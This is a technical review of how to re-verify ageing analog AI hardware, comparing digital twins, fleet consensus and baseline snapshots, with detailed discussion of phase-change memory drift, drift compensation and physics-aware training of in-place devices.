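# What to compare an ageing analog AI model with when no exact copy of it exists

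## What re-verification needs and what an analog model cannot supply

Re-verification means repeating, during a device's service life, the checks that justified putting it into service. For an AI model, the natural check is to compare the model in use with a golden reference, an exact, trusted original whose outputs define what the model should produce. Nearly all AI models today are digital, and a golden reference for a digital model is easy to store. Some engineers, however, build analog models, neural networks whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are physical quantities such as electrical conductances, because this hardware can use far less energy. Analog models change as the hardware ages, and nobody can make an exact copy of one, so the people responsible for the device have to choose a substitute for the golden reference.

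### Checking a digital model

A digital model is a set of files. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing a single digit of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same modern hash, so two copies with equal hashes can be treated as identical. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard that uses hashes to verify models. The publisher lists every file of the model with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that nobody has changed the list or the files.

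A matching hash shows only that the files are unchanged, and the fault may lie in the software or the chips that run them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug in the service through which Anthropic runs its models for users, which lowered the quality of answers for weeks before anyone noticed. They propose running the suspect system's inputs and outputs through a trusted copy of the model. If both sides use the same hardware and suitably written software, the verifier can require the results to match exactly.

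In ordinary service, even digital models fall short of that, because the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers affects the last digits of the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through the same model and software gave 80 different outputs. They therefore use the same random seed for the model being checked and the trusted copy, and score how far each output token (a word or piece of a word) lies from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Over 98% of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the score separates a correctly run model almost perfectly from one whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. The numerical noise in this method comes from running the model, while the stored weights stay the same and match the verifier's copy exactly.

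### The analog crossbar

The usual analog design is the crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a small memory device at every crossing. Each device's conductance, which measures how easily current passes through it, holds one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents on a column add up. The current on column j is therefore

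I_j = G_1j · v_1 + G_2j · v_2 + …

With 0.1 and 0.2 volts on two rows, and devices of 200 and 150 microsiemens (µS, the unit of conductance), the column carries 20 + 30 = 50 microamperes. The whole grid multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights in one physical step, and this multiplication is the main operation in a neural network. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital values. A conductance cannot be negative, so many chips use a pair of devices for each weight and take the difference between them. The design saves energy because the weights never move between memory and processor. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a widely used digital AI processor, for models small enough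 to fit.

Programming noise, the error that remains between the intended weight and the conductance actually written, is one obstacle to copying an analog chip. Read noise is another. *RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) simulates chips with 256 conductance levels between 133 and 233 µS, so neighbouring levels are about 0.4 µS apart. The read noise alone is 1 µS in the best of the six simulated chips and 10 µS in the worst. Copying a chip cell by cell would carry over the reading errors and add new programming noise.

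Even a perfect writing process would not make two chips behave alike, because each has its own manufacturing flaws, such as cells stuck at a wrong value. Training can depend on such differences. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) describes a training procedure that also chose which of a device's electrodes carried inputs and which carried control signals, out of 210 possible configurations. The procedure favoured different configurations for device B than for device A.

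The conductance that stores each weight also changes gradually, which is called conductance drift. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) models this drift in memory cells that slowly leak, at 10, 30 and 60 days after programming, and gives both the average change and the spread around it. The spread is harder to correct. A chip can compensate for a uniform loss by multiplying its outputs by one number, but no single number corrects cells that leak at different rates.

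Drift and other hardware errors can together greatly reduce accuracy. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta, an image classifier fell from 84.5% to 37.4% accuracy one day after programming, and the language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. These figures include errors from 6-bit converters as well as drift. A poor score is weak evidence that the hardware has worn out, because the two models recovered to 82.9% and 72.2% on the same simulated hardware once the researchers rewrote the weights in a mathematically equivalent form that is less sensitive to the errors.

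Drift also limits what a single factory check can guarantee. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden calculate a statistical guarantee for one chip from 5,000 images that were not used to tune it. The chip gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough, which was about 71% of the time. The 95% upper bound on its error rate among those answers averaged 7.83% over five runs. The six simulated chips differ in noise and stuck cells, but the listed faults do not include drift. Such a bound applies to the chip as tested, so a chip that has drifted for a year would need a new bound.

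### Written weights and learning in place

The reference available for a later check depends on how the weights got into the device. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural networks, describes one route in which engineers train a digital model with standard methods and then transfer the finished parameters to the hardware in a single programming step. The device never matches those parameters exactly, but the digital file remains as a record of the original its makers intended.

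The same review describes learning within the material, where the physical device computes or approximates its own corrections. *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) studies one example, an electronic network of self-adjusting resistors. Each resistor adjusts itself according to the voltage across it in two electrical states, one in which the network produces its own output and one in which the experimenters nudge the output towards the right answer. No digital model takes part and no file of intended weights ever exists, so the experimenters can say what task they wanted the network to perform, but they have no list of the conductances it should have.

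Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term mortal computation in 2022 for learned computation that works only on the hardware that learned it. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes him as saying that the learned parameter values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation dies with the hardware. Digital models are immortal in this sense because the same weights run on any suitable machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes the benefits of mortal computation as very low power use and learning that exploits a device's quirks without a good model of them. The second benefit makes re-verification awkward, because if the learning never needed a model of the device, quite possibly nobody has one. A younger device can learn to mimic an older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this slow, and it does not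 yield an exact copy.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include networks that engineers trained digitally and then had to fine-tune on one particular chip. When such a chip fails, the intended weights survive and only the fine-tuning is lost. Kleiner adds that Hinton's own text allows two readings. A mortal computation may be an ordinary computation that an outside programmer knows only in part, or it may escape some of the limits that define ordinary digital computation. Under the first reading, enough measurement could in principle produce an exact digital model of the device, while under the second, a digital model might only ever be an approximation. In practice, engineers work with approximations in either case.

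### Three substitutes for the original

A digital twin is a digital model meant to predict what one particular device should output, now or at a given age. An engineer uses it to check whether the device is what its makers intended. If someone wrote the weights into the device, the simplest twin is the stored weights running on an ordinary computer. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden make this comparison in simulation. They average the difference between the raw outputs of a chip and the outputs of the clean digital network across 3,000 images, then subtract that average as the chip's constant bias. A more ambitious twin also predicts how the outputs should change with age, and its user has to trust that prediction. If the device learned in place, someone must build the twin from measurements of the device, so the twin shows what the device did when it was measured, not what anyone intended. Large devices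 may also be hard to simulate. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses analog devices with as many as 10^18 parameters, and simulating a single pass through one that size would take at least 10^18 arithmetic operations.

Fleet consensus is the typical behaviour of sibling devices, meaning devices of the same design that were given the same weights or the same training procedure. Comparing a device with its siblings requires no digital original, but the user has to trust that the siblings did not all go wrong in the same way. Typical behaviour may also be poor. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden averaged the outputs of all six simulated chips, accuracy was 75.32%, against 81.00% for the best chip alone. They had chosen chips ranging from mildly to very noisy, so a real production batch might agree much better, but the average still moved towards the bad chips.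 For siblings that learned in place, the comparison should probably use outputs rather than internal settings, since training can reach the same behaviour through different settings.

Checking whether a device has changed requires a baseline snapshot, a record of the device's own outputs or internal readings made early in its life. The outputs are responses to a probe set, the fixed inputs presented at each check. A snapshot needs only one device and no theory of how it works, and it is equally suitable whether the weights were written to the device or learned in place. The record is digital, so a hash can show that nobody has edited it since. But if the device was already faulty when someone made the snapshot, the fault becomes part of the standard, and every later check will pass it.

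### Tolerance, errors and shared change

No check on an analog device can require exact equality, because read noise makes even two successive readings of the same device differ. The verifier has to set a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as a pass. A sound device that fails the check is a false alarm, and a device that passes despite having changed in a way that matters is a missed change. With the same reference and probes, a wider tolerance means fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

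Karvonen and colleagues ran into this trade-off with digital models. They set their threshold from the scores of systems known to be sound, and they can pool scores from several kinds of hardware so that ordinary differences between processors do not set off alarms. For one of their models, pooling two types of Nvidia processor widened the range of normal scores so much that a small change in the sampling settings became hard to detect, though larger faults still stood out. They also found that a single token usually gives too little information and that scores become reliable only when they combine many tokens. An analog check can similarly reduce random noise by averaging over many probes or repeated readings, but averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time.

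A common-mode change affects a device and its reference alike, so it does not show in the difference between them. For example, a crossbar can store a weight of 50 µS as the difference between paired conductances of 200 µS and 150 µS. If both devices lose 10 µS, the difference is 190 − 140, still 50 µS. If both lose 10% instead, the difference shrinks to 45 µS, so the cancellation is incomplete. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) lists this cancellation among the advantages of the paired design, because the two devices age together and their shared drift cancels to first order. The same effect hinders re-verification, because when a whole fleet drifts by the same amount, each device still agrees with the others and no comparison within the fleet can reveal the change. A stored twin or an early snapshot does not drift with the hardware and could reveal it.

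The reference can also introduce an error. Some chips subtract a measured reference column from every output column, and Karfakis and Gupta point out that noise in that column then appears in all the outputs at once. Someone who looked only at the results could mistake a fault in the reference for a fault in the whole array.

### Four causes of the same difference

Suppose a device agreed with its reference on 990 of 1,000 probes in January and on 960 in June. At least four things could explain the drop.

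The device may have aged harmlessly. In phase-change memory, a common material for analog weights, drift weakens all the outputs of an array together, and Karfakis and Gupta restore the average level with a single multiplication. Even without that correction, a classifier that picks the largest output would mostly give the same answers, and the lost agreements might all be on inputs where its top outputs were already nearly equal. Harmful ageing can produce the same number of lost agreements, for instance if a few cells have failed and the device now gets one kind of input wrong.

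A device that learns in place is also supposed to change its outputs, and Ulmann and colleagues expect even devices with written weights to need periodic retraining or recalibration when they drift. After such maintenance, a difference from the old snapshot may mean that the maintenance worked. Tampering is the remaining possibility, and it may not affect the count, because an attacker could alter the device's response only to inputs outside the probe set and leave all 1,000 answers unchanged.

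The experiments of Dillavou and colleagues show how closely ageing-like change and learning can mix. They describe the motion of their network's adjustable settings, G, by

dG/dt = −γ ∂C/∂G + B

The first term on the right represents learning. It moves the settings at a rate γ in the direction that reduces C, the measure of mismatch that the network minimises. The second term, B, is a small constant bias caused by imperfect components. Many combinations of settings solve a simple task equally well, and among these the learning term vanishes but the bias remains, so the settings keep drifting. The network stays correct on the task it is being trained on while losing its ability to do an earlier one. A probe set drawn only from the current task would miss this loss. Whether ageing counts as harmful therefore depends on what the device is for.

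Reading the settings shows only the sum of the two terms. Dillavou and colleagues measured the bias separately, but their network had only two adjustable resistors, so they could plot its solutions on a plane. For a larger device, identifying the cause would more likely require evidence from outside the comparison, such as maintenance records, temperature history, or a list of who had access.

### How directly anyone has studied the problem

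Targeted searches of preprints found no study comparing these three references on an ageing analog AI model, though they could have missed work in industry. The nearest discussion is by Wright and colleagues, who propose building trained networks permanently into glass or semiconductor structures. They expect manufacturing variations and later damage to make each device slightly different, and they call for careful tracking of performance, with eventual repair or replacement. They judge that the regular testing used for cars would carry over only in part, because nobody yet knows the important ways such a device would fail or what the symptoms would be. This is an informed opinion from applied physicists who say that AI safety is not their field, and they report no test of any reference.

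Formal verification addresses a related problem. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a mathematical model of the circuit to calculate the range of outputs that manufacturing variation could produce. The method cuts the calculation time from as much as a day to seconds, and the calculated range encloses up to 99% of sampled variations. It covers differences among circuits as manufactured, and is little help in determining whether one particular circuit has changed since last year.

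Most of the evidence on the three references therefore comes from people working on other problems. Chip engineers wanted to recover lost accuracy or find circuits that someone had altered. Operators of buses and ocean instruments wanted to know which unit needed attention, and doctors wanted to know whether an athlete's brain had recovered. The keepers of the kilogram faced the clearest case of the difficulty, because every weight they could compare it with might also have changed.

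## Phase-change memory chips compared with their stored digital weights

A digital twin is most likely to work when the weights existed in digital form before they were written into hardware. This is usually true of phase-change memory chips, unlike devices that learned in place, so a verifier can later compare the chip with its stored weights. But every cell starts to drift from its intended value within seconds of programming, so the verifier needs to know how far a healthy cell should have drifted by the day of the check.

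### The drift law

A phase-change cell is a tiny volume of alloy between two electrodes, commonly an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium known as GST. The alloy conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass. A short, strong current pulse melts part of the crystal, which then cools too quickly to crystallise again, and the size of the glassy region sets the conductance. The glass is unstable. Its atoms slowly settle into a more relaxed arrangement, and in GST the cell conducts less as they do. Engineers describe the decline with a power law:

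G(t) = G(t0) · (t/t0)^(−ν)

Here G(t0) is the conductance at a time t0 soon after programming, G(t) is the conductance at a later time t, and ν (nu) is the drift exponent. The fraction of conductance lost depends only on the ratio of the two times, so each tenfold increase in age reduces the conductance by the same fraction. With ν = 0.06, that fraction is about 13%, whether the cell ages from 25 seconds to four minutes or from one month to ten months.

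Suppose two cells both measure 20 µS at t0 = 25 seconds, and someone measures them again when t/t0 reaches 10^6, a little over nine months later. A cell with ν = 0.05 keeps 10^(−0.30), or about 50%, of its conductance and measures 10.0 µS. A cell with ν = 0.06 keeps 10^(−0.36), or about 44%, and measures 8.7 µS. If the chip corrects both by the first cell's factor, the first returns to 20 µS but the second reaches only 17.4 µS, about 13% too low. This error depends on the difference between the exponents. Two cells with ν = 0.06 would need a larger correction, but a single factor would restore them both.

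The exponents of real cells do differ. *Impact of conductance drift on multi-PCM synaptic architectures* (2019) used the average behaviour of 10,000 GST cells to show that the exponent depends on the conductance a cell holds. It also found that drift can restart with its earlier history erased, so t has to count from the last restart. If a chip's records date the last restart to a year ago but it happened a month ago, cells with ν = 0.06 will conduct about 16% more than the law predicts, and a sound chip will appear faulty.

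### One network followed for a day

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM and three universities tested how drift affects a network of realistic size. They used ResNet-32, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added random noise to the weights during training so that the network would tolerate imprecise hardware, then wrote its 361,722 weights into 723,444 cells of a prototype chip, two cells to a weight. One cell of each pair stored the size of the weight and the other was left near zero conductance, so there was little of the cancellation that occurs when both cells have substantial conductance and drift together.

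To write a cell, the chip applied a pulse, read the conductance and adjusted the next pulse, repeating this up to 55 times until the reading was within 0.25 µS of the target, on a scale that ended at 25 µS. This worked for 99.1% of the cells with nonzero targets. The researchers then read the conductances at intervals over one day, and a computer, not the chip, calculated how a network with those weights would classify the test images. The experiment therefore included the ageing of physical cells but left out some errors of a complete chip, such as voltage lost along the wires.

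The digital network scored 93.87%. The weights read from the chip scored 93.75% at 25 seconds, but without correction the score fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. A typical cell had lost only about 20% of its conductance by then, since the average drift exponent was about 0.06. This loss weakened the weights enough to keep signals from passing properly through the network's layers. A verifier who compared the uncorrected outputs with the digital network's would have concluded after 17 minutes that the chip was ruined, although most of the damage was easy to reverse.

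Joshi and colleagues reversed it with a method called global drift compensation. Soon after programming, the chip stores the total conductance of some of its columns. Later it applies a fixed voltage V to all the rows, adds up the currents from the same columns and calculates

α = (sum of the column currents now) / (V × sum of the conductances at t0)

The chip then divides its outputs by α. If the currents have fallen to 80% of their first value, α is 0.8, and dividing by it raises the outputs by 25%. With a separate α for each layer, the accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the whole day. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes a variant in which the chip processes known test inputs immediately after programming and again later, then calculates its factor from the change in the total size of the outputs.

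Global drift compensation uses a baseline snapshot as its reference, reduced to one number per layer. The method needs no ageing model or clock, which removes two possible sources of error, but one number cannot show which cells have changed. If 50 cells fail completely in a layer of 1,000 cells at 10 µS each, the total current falls by 5%, which looks like slightly faster drift. The chip then strengthens the outputs of the 950 working cells, which restores the average but not the 50 missing weights.

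Even in the experiment, the network lost some accuracy. Joshi and colleagues traced the random fluctuations in accuracy to electrical noise and the steady decline to differences in drift between cells. To recover more accuracy, they used batch normalisation, a digital step after most layers that shifts and rescales the signals using averages recorded in training. Their method, AdaBS, remeasures those averages on the aged weights using 2,600 training images. It kept accuracy above 93.5% for the day. They attribute the gain to fitting a separate scale and shift for every column, whereas global compensation uses one factor for all columns. Their full-year results come from a simulation that extends the behaviour measured over one day.

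### Cells that drift less

More recent work has reduced the drift itself. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) place a thin, slightly conducting carbon film alongside the phase-change alloy. Current can bypass the glassy region through the film, so the ageing of the glass affects the reading less. One version of the design had a median drift exponent of 0.006 across 64 cells in a 10 × 8 array. The team also multiplied inputs by weights in the array itself with more than 5 bits of precision, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they give for similar memories.

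Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift*, instead used a different alloy, CrTe3, a compound of chromium and tellurium whose glassy form lacks the structural features that relax in GST. Its drift exponent was about 0.001 at room temperature and only about 0.004 at 165 °C. To test longer storage, they measured two films for 10 hours, left them in air for three days and measured them for another 10 hours. The exponent was still about 0.001. Individual memory cells gave similar values after 200,000 switching cycles.

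The table applies the drift law to these exponents. The last column is a calculation over a far longer period than anyone measured.

| Cell | Drift exponent ν | Conductance left at t/t0 = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Glassy GST film, measured by Wang and colleagues | 0.11 | 22% |
| Chip of Joshi and colleagues, average | 0.06 | 44% |
| Cells with a carbon film, from Syed and colleagues, median | 0.006 | 92% |
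| CrTe3, from Wang and colleagues | 0.001 | 99% |

If these exponents hold for years and in large arrays, the stored weights will be a much better reference than they were in 2020. Whether they will hold is still very uncertain. An array of 80 cells cannot hold ResNet-32, and the largest CrTe3 array that Wang and colleagues describe is 2 × 2 and helped a small vehicle follow a path. The longest hardware run of a network of useful size among these experiments is still the one-day run in 2020.

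Cells with low drift are still sensitive to temperature. Syed and colleagues measured the activation energy, which governs how strongly warmth raises a cell's conductance, as 0.29 electronvolts for the glassy alloy and a mean close to 0.10 for complete cells with the carbon film. By the standard formula, warming from 25 °C to 35 °C would raise the conductance by about 44% in the first case and 13% in the second. These values are for cells in their glassy, low-conductance state, where the effect is largest. Still, a verifier who took the snapshot in a cool room and repeated the check in a warm one could easily mistake the temperature change for a fault, or miss months of drift because the warmth had offset it.

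### Reference cells that age with the weights

One way to account for both drift and temperature is to measure each weight against another cell on the same chip. The 2010 review *Phase change memory technology* suggested that a few cells of known state might show how far the rest of their block had drifted. It also warned that short-term drift appears to be random and vary from cell to cell.

Antolini, Paolino and colleagues (2023), in *Combined HW/SW Drift and Variability Mitigation for PCM-based Analog In-memory Computing*, built the idea into a test chip with twelve inputs. Each weight in this chip is the ratio of a weight cell's conductance g to a reference cell's conductance g_ref. If both cells obey the drift law, then

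g(t)/g_ref(t) = [g(t0)/g_ref(t0)] · (t/t0)^(−(ν − ν_ref))

and only the difference between the two exponents still causes drift. The circuit does the division by timing. The reference cell's current determines how long the chip collects current from the weight cells, so as the reference cell weakens, the chip collects for longer. This costs one cell in each row.

The method assumes that the reference cell ages as the weights do. A reference cell with ν = 0.05 and a weight with ν = 0.06 reproduce the 13% error of the earlier example. Because the exponent varies with the stored conductance, the choice of reference level matters, and Antolini and colleagues found that about half the maximum conductance worked best. They then compared the reference cell with a fixed resistor, which does not drift with the memory cells. Accuracy in this test means 100% minus the standard deviation of the error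 in the chip's sums. (The paper gives both 14 and 18 hours as the time of the second reading.)

| Time of reading | With a reference cell | With a fixed resistor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, room temperature | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| 14 or 18 hours, room temperature | 96.8% | 90.3% |
| After 24 hours at 90 °C | 94.8% | 81.9% |

The reference cell reduced the average drift by up to a factor of ten, but slightly increased the spread because its own irregularities affected every weight it corrected. When the researchers simulated two image classifiers with the measured drift, the heated and corrected versions lost about 3 and 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. *A Readout Scheme for PCM-Based Analog in-Memory Computing With Drift Compensation* (Antolini, Lico and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a later chip, including longer heating. The chip showed almost no average decline at room temperature, but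 after 64 hours at 85 °C the correction reduced the decline only threefold.

This method works well for someone who only wants right answers, but it makes re-verification harder because it turns ageing into a common-mode change. If a chip spends a month in an overheated cabinet and its reference cells and weights weaken together, the outputs barely change, so checking them won't reveal the ageing. To detect it, the verifier has to measure the reference cells against something outside the phase-change array, such as a fixed resistor. Conversely, if one reference cell loses an extra 10% of its conductance, every weight in its row appears about 11% too large, even though none has changed.

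### Three twins of the same chip

The verifier still has to decide whether the twin should run the weights as originally stored, the weights as an average chip of that age would hold them, or weights fitted to recent readings from this particular chip. What counts as a fault depends on this choice.

The original digital weights record what the makers intended, and nothing that later happens to the chip can alter them. But comparing the chip with them makes ordinary ageing look like a fault, as the collapse to 10% accuracy shows. Rescaling the outputs first removes most of this false alarm, but not the differences between cells. A tolerance wide enough to accept a cell that has drifted 13% too far will also accept a cell that someone has deliberately changed by 13%. This problem would be smaller with the newer cells. If their drift exponents differed by 0.001, the error left after rescaling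 would be about 1.4% at t/t0 = 10^6.

A chip may also have two sets of original numbers, the trained weights and the conductances it was meant to be programmed with. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* describes an algorithm that chooses these programming targets to allow for writing errors and later drift, so they can deliberately differ from a direct translation of the trained weights. The makers of such a chip would need to keep both files, using the trained weights as the reference for the network's outputs and the programming targets as the reference for readings of single cells.

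Engineers can age the stored weights with a population model, a statistical description of drift measured across many cells. Joshi and colleagues gave each simulated cell a random drift exponent, with an average and spread that depended on the cell's target conductance, and added noise. The simulation matched the real chip's accuracy over a day. *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) describes a similar digital emulator and checks it against a platform with a million cells. Resistive memory is a different technology and needs a different model. *VeRA+* (2026) uses one in which the average conductance rises with the logarithm of time. The random spread in that model is already about 0.41 µS after one second, when the average shift is zero, and a further variation of about 5% allows for differences between devices.

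Such a model predicts a range of outcomes, so *AnalogNAS* (Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues, 2023), a method for designing networks that withstand drift, calculates accuracy over many simulated trials. A verifier could do the same and pass any chip whose results fall inside the normal range. The usefulness of this test depends on what the verifier measures. Suppose the exponents of sound cells average 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented figure). At t/t0 = 10^6, a sound cell could easily be 14% above or below the typical value, so a fault of that size in one cell would not be noticeable. If the cells vary independently, the average of 400 of them should be within about 0.7% of the typical value, and a fault that affected a whole column by 14% would be obvious.

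The population model therefore misses the peculiarities of the individual chip, some of which are large. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports measurements of 16,384 phase-change cells, some of which jumped between distinct conductance levels. Its noise model leaves out the jumps because they were expected to matter only over much longer times, but those are the times that matter for re-verification. A twin built on that model would predict smooth behaviour from cells that had been jumping since they were made, and a check based on it could not distinguish those original jumps from new faults.

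**Weights refitted to the chip** come from measuring the chip and adjusting its digital twin until the two agree. The fitted twin includes the chip's slow, fast and dead cells, so it predicts the next outputs better than either alternative. However, a fit made after a fault also includes the fault. If a tenth of the cells fail and an engineer then refits the twin, the chip will still match it, and the comparison will miss the failure.

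Rudge, Izzo and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*, give an idea of how much damage a refit can hide. They simulated an analog network that steers a spacecraft and set 10% of its cells to their minimum conductance. The network's error, which measures how far its steering directions are from the best ones, rose to about 0.34. Retraining around the dead cells reduced it to about 0.086, close to the roughly 0.07 of an undamaged network. They retrained the network itself rather than a twin of it, and the result is a success for their purpose. But a verifier who checked only the error would find almost nothing wrong with a chip that had lost a tenth of its cells.

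This risk is milder with AdaBS, which refits only averages and leaves the weights alone, but it can still bring a damaged column's outputs back to their usual mean and spread. The numbers it changes are useful evidence if someone keeps them, and so is the factor α in global drift compensation. With an exponent of 0.06 and a first reading at 25 seconds, α should be about 0.61 after one day. A layer with α = 0.45 needs an explanation even if its corrected accuracy is excellent.

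This suggests using the refitted twin for a narrower job. The engineer would keep every earlier fit, allow each new fit to change only a few numbers (perhaps one factor per column), and compare those numbers with both the previous fit and the population model. The engineer would then test the new fit on probes left out of the fitting, and keep the original weights as the standard for what the network is supposed to do. Nobody in the work described here has tested this combination on a chip that aged for years, so it is unknown how many real faults it would catch. A large, sudden change in one column ought to be easy to see, but slow damage that resembles normal drift would be much harder to detect because each fit would differ only a little from the one before.

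### Storage, ageing and readout

All three twins start from a stored file, and the verifier has to trust that nobody has altered it. Hashes and signatures can show whether the weights have been changed, and they should also protect the numbers that the corrections depend on. For example, in global drift compensation, the chip's own digital memory stores the total conductance measured at t0. If that number became 10% too small, the calculated α would be too large and every output of the layer would be 10% too weak, even though no cell had changed.

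The ageing model can be wrong even if its formula is perfectly preserved. A model fitted to one day of data may fail after five years, and one fitted in a laboratory at room temperature may not describe a chip that ran hot. Heating tests help, but they assume that a day at 90 °C produces the same changes as a longer period of normal use. Test-set accuracy is also a limited check on the ageing model, because two chips can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Analog noise may also change which requests a language model refuses.

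The last assumption concerns the circuits that read the cells. If a converter's gain falls by 5%, every conductance appears 5% lower, and the verifier may mistake this for drift. Joshi and colleagues calibrated their readout against resistors on the chip. In 2023, Antolini and colleagues used a special test mode that replaced the memory cells with resistors. In 10,000 random calculations, the circuits alone were accurate to 98.9% for positive weights and 98.4% for negative ones, with no significant differences between four chips. Repeating such a test at every check would separate readout faults from memory faults, if the resistors had stayed constant. It would not reveal that someone had altered the chip to report the expected conductances while computing with others. To detect that, the verifier would need instruments outside the chip, or probes that pass through exactly the same circuits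 as ordinary work.

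## Devices trained in place, whose digital twin has to be learned

Unlike a phase-change chip, a device trained in place has no file of stored weights, so its digital twin has to be learned from measurements of the device. Experiments on physical neural networks give some idea of how accurate such a twin can be. These networks compute with a physical process, such as a vibration or a pulse of light, and training adjusts that process directly, even if it looks nothing like the arithmetic of an ordinary neural network.

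Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) trained three systems of this kind in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*. The first was a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker coil while a microphone recorded the sound, the second was a small circuit containing a transistor, and the third was a crystal that turned infrared laser pulses into blue light. A computer encoded the input data and the adjustable settings in the force on the plate, the voltage applied to the circuit or the colours of the laser pulse. It then measured the output and sent it through the same apparatus again, so each pass served as one layer of a network.

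The settings were therefore numbers on a computer, which makes these networks easier to document than the self-adjusting resistors of Dillavou and colleagues. But the settings alone do not determine what the network computes. One laser network had about 250 settings, and their effect depended on the shape of a pulse too complex for a simple one-dimensional model of light. Predicting the output required a digital twin of the apparatus as well as the list of settings.

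### Physics-aware training

Training a network requires calculating how much the error would rise or fall if each setting changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients, and the standard method, backpropagation, calculates all of them in one backward pass through the network's equations. For a vibrating plate, the computer has no equations to differentiate. The experimenters could change one setting at a time and measure the effect, but a network with a million settings would need about a million runs for every training step. Wright and colleagues instead use a method they call physics-aware training, which takes the gradients from a digital twin and everything else from the device. Each training step goes as follows.

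1. The computer sends a training example and the current settings to the device.
2. The device produces an output, which the computer measures after every layer.
3. The computer compares the final output with the desired one.
4. The twin estimates how the error would change with each setting, using the inputs that each layer actually received.
5. The computer moves the settings a little in the direction that should reduce the error, then starts again with another example.

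In symbols, with x for the input, θ (theta) for the settings, f_p for the physical device and f_m for its digital model:

y = f_p(x, θ)

g_θ = (∂f_m/∂θ)ᵀ · g_y

The computer uses the measured output y to calculate g_y, the slope of the error with respect to y. The twin then converts g_y into g_θ, an estimate of the error's slope with respect to the settings.

Suppose a device has one setting and gives an output of 0.7 when the right answer is 1.0, while its twin predicts 1.1. Training with the twin alone would turn the setting down because the predicted output is too high, and the real output would fall further below 1.0. Physics-aware training uses the measured 0.7 and turns the setting up. If the twin's slope is 2 and the device's is 1.5, the step is the wrong size but goes in the right direction. In principle, the method makes progress whenever the estimated gradient is less than 90 degrees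 from the true one.

This lets the method tolerate large errors in the twin. In a test on handwritten digits, Wright and colleagues let the twin differ from a simulated device by more than 20%, and the trained network still scored 99.1%. A well-trained device can therefore have a poor twin, so a verifier should test the twin left over from training before using it as a reference.

### Accuracy with and without the device

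The researchers also tried training in simulation alone, using the twin for every step and then loading the finished settings onto the real apparatus. They added a model of each system's noise to give this approach a fair chance. The simulation result for the plate comes from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021).

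| System and task | Typical twin error per output | Accuracy with physics-aware training | Accuracy with simulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses, seven spoken vowels | 1–2% | 93% | about 40% at best |
| Metal plate, handwritten digits | about 1% | 87% | usually a few points lower |
| Transistor circuit, handwritten digits | 5–10% | 93% | no figure in the main text |
| Laser pulses after digital input layers, handwritten digits | 1–2% | 97% | no figure in the main text |

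For the vowels, a twin that was wrong by only 1 or 2% per output produced a network that failed more than half the time. The test set had only 49 vowels, each worth about two percentage points, but its small size cannot account for a gap of 53 points.

Part of the explanation is that errors grow from layer to layer. The 2021 version illustrates this with an imaginary device that calculates 2x^1.1 and a twin that calculates 2.01x^1.1. After one layer the twin is off by 0.5%. Each further layer increases the existing error by about a tenth and adds another 0.5%, so the twin is off by 3% after five layers and about 30% after 20.

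Errors also grow during training, which can take 100,000 steps or more. Each step depends on the one before, and the settings can drift into a region where the twin is especially inaccurate. In a simulated version of the vowel task, training on the twin alone helped for about 300 rounds and then made the network worse.

Because the error grows during training, the 53 points overstate how badly a twin would predict a finished device. A verifier isn't searching for new settings, so the twin has to be right only at the settings where training stopped, and its makers can take most of their measurements there. The growth in error from layer to layer remains a problem unless they fit one twin to the whole network instead of joining twins of single layers.

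The metal plate was much easier to model because its response was almost perfectly linear. A simple linear twin matched it well, and three rounds of training on the real plate recovered the few points lost in simulation. But several linear layers in a row amount to a single matrix multiplication, which cannot do what a deep network does. The devices most worth building for AI are nonlinear, and the laser result suggests that their twins will need much more care.

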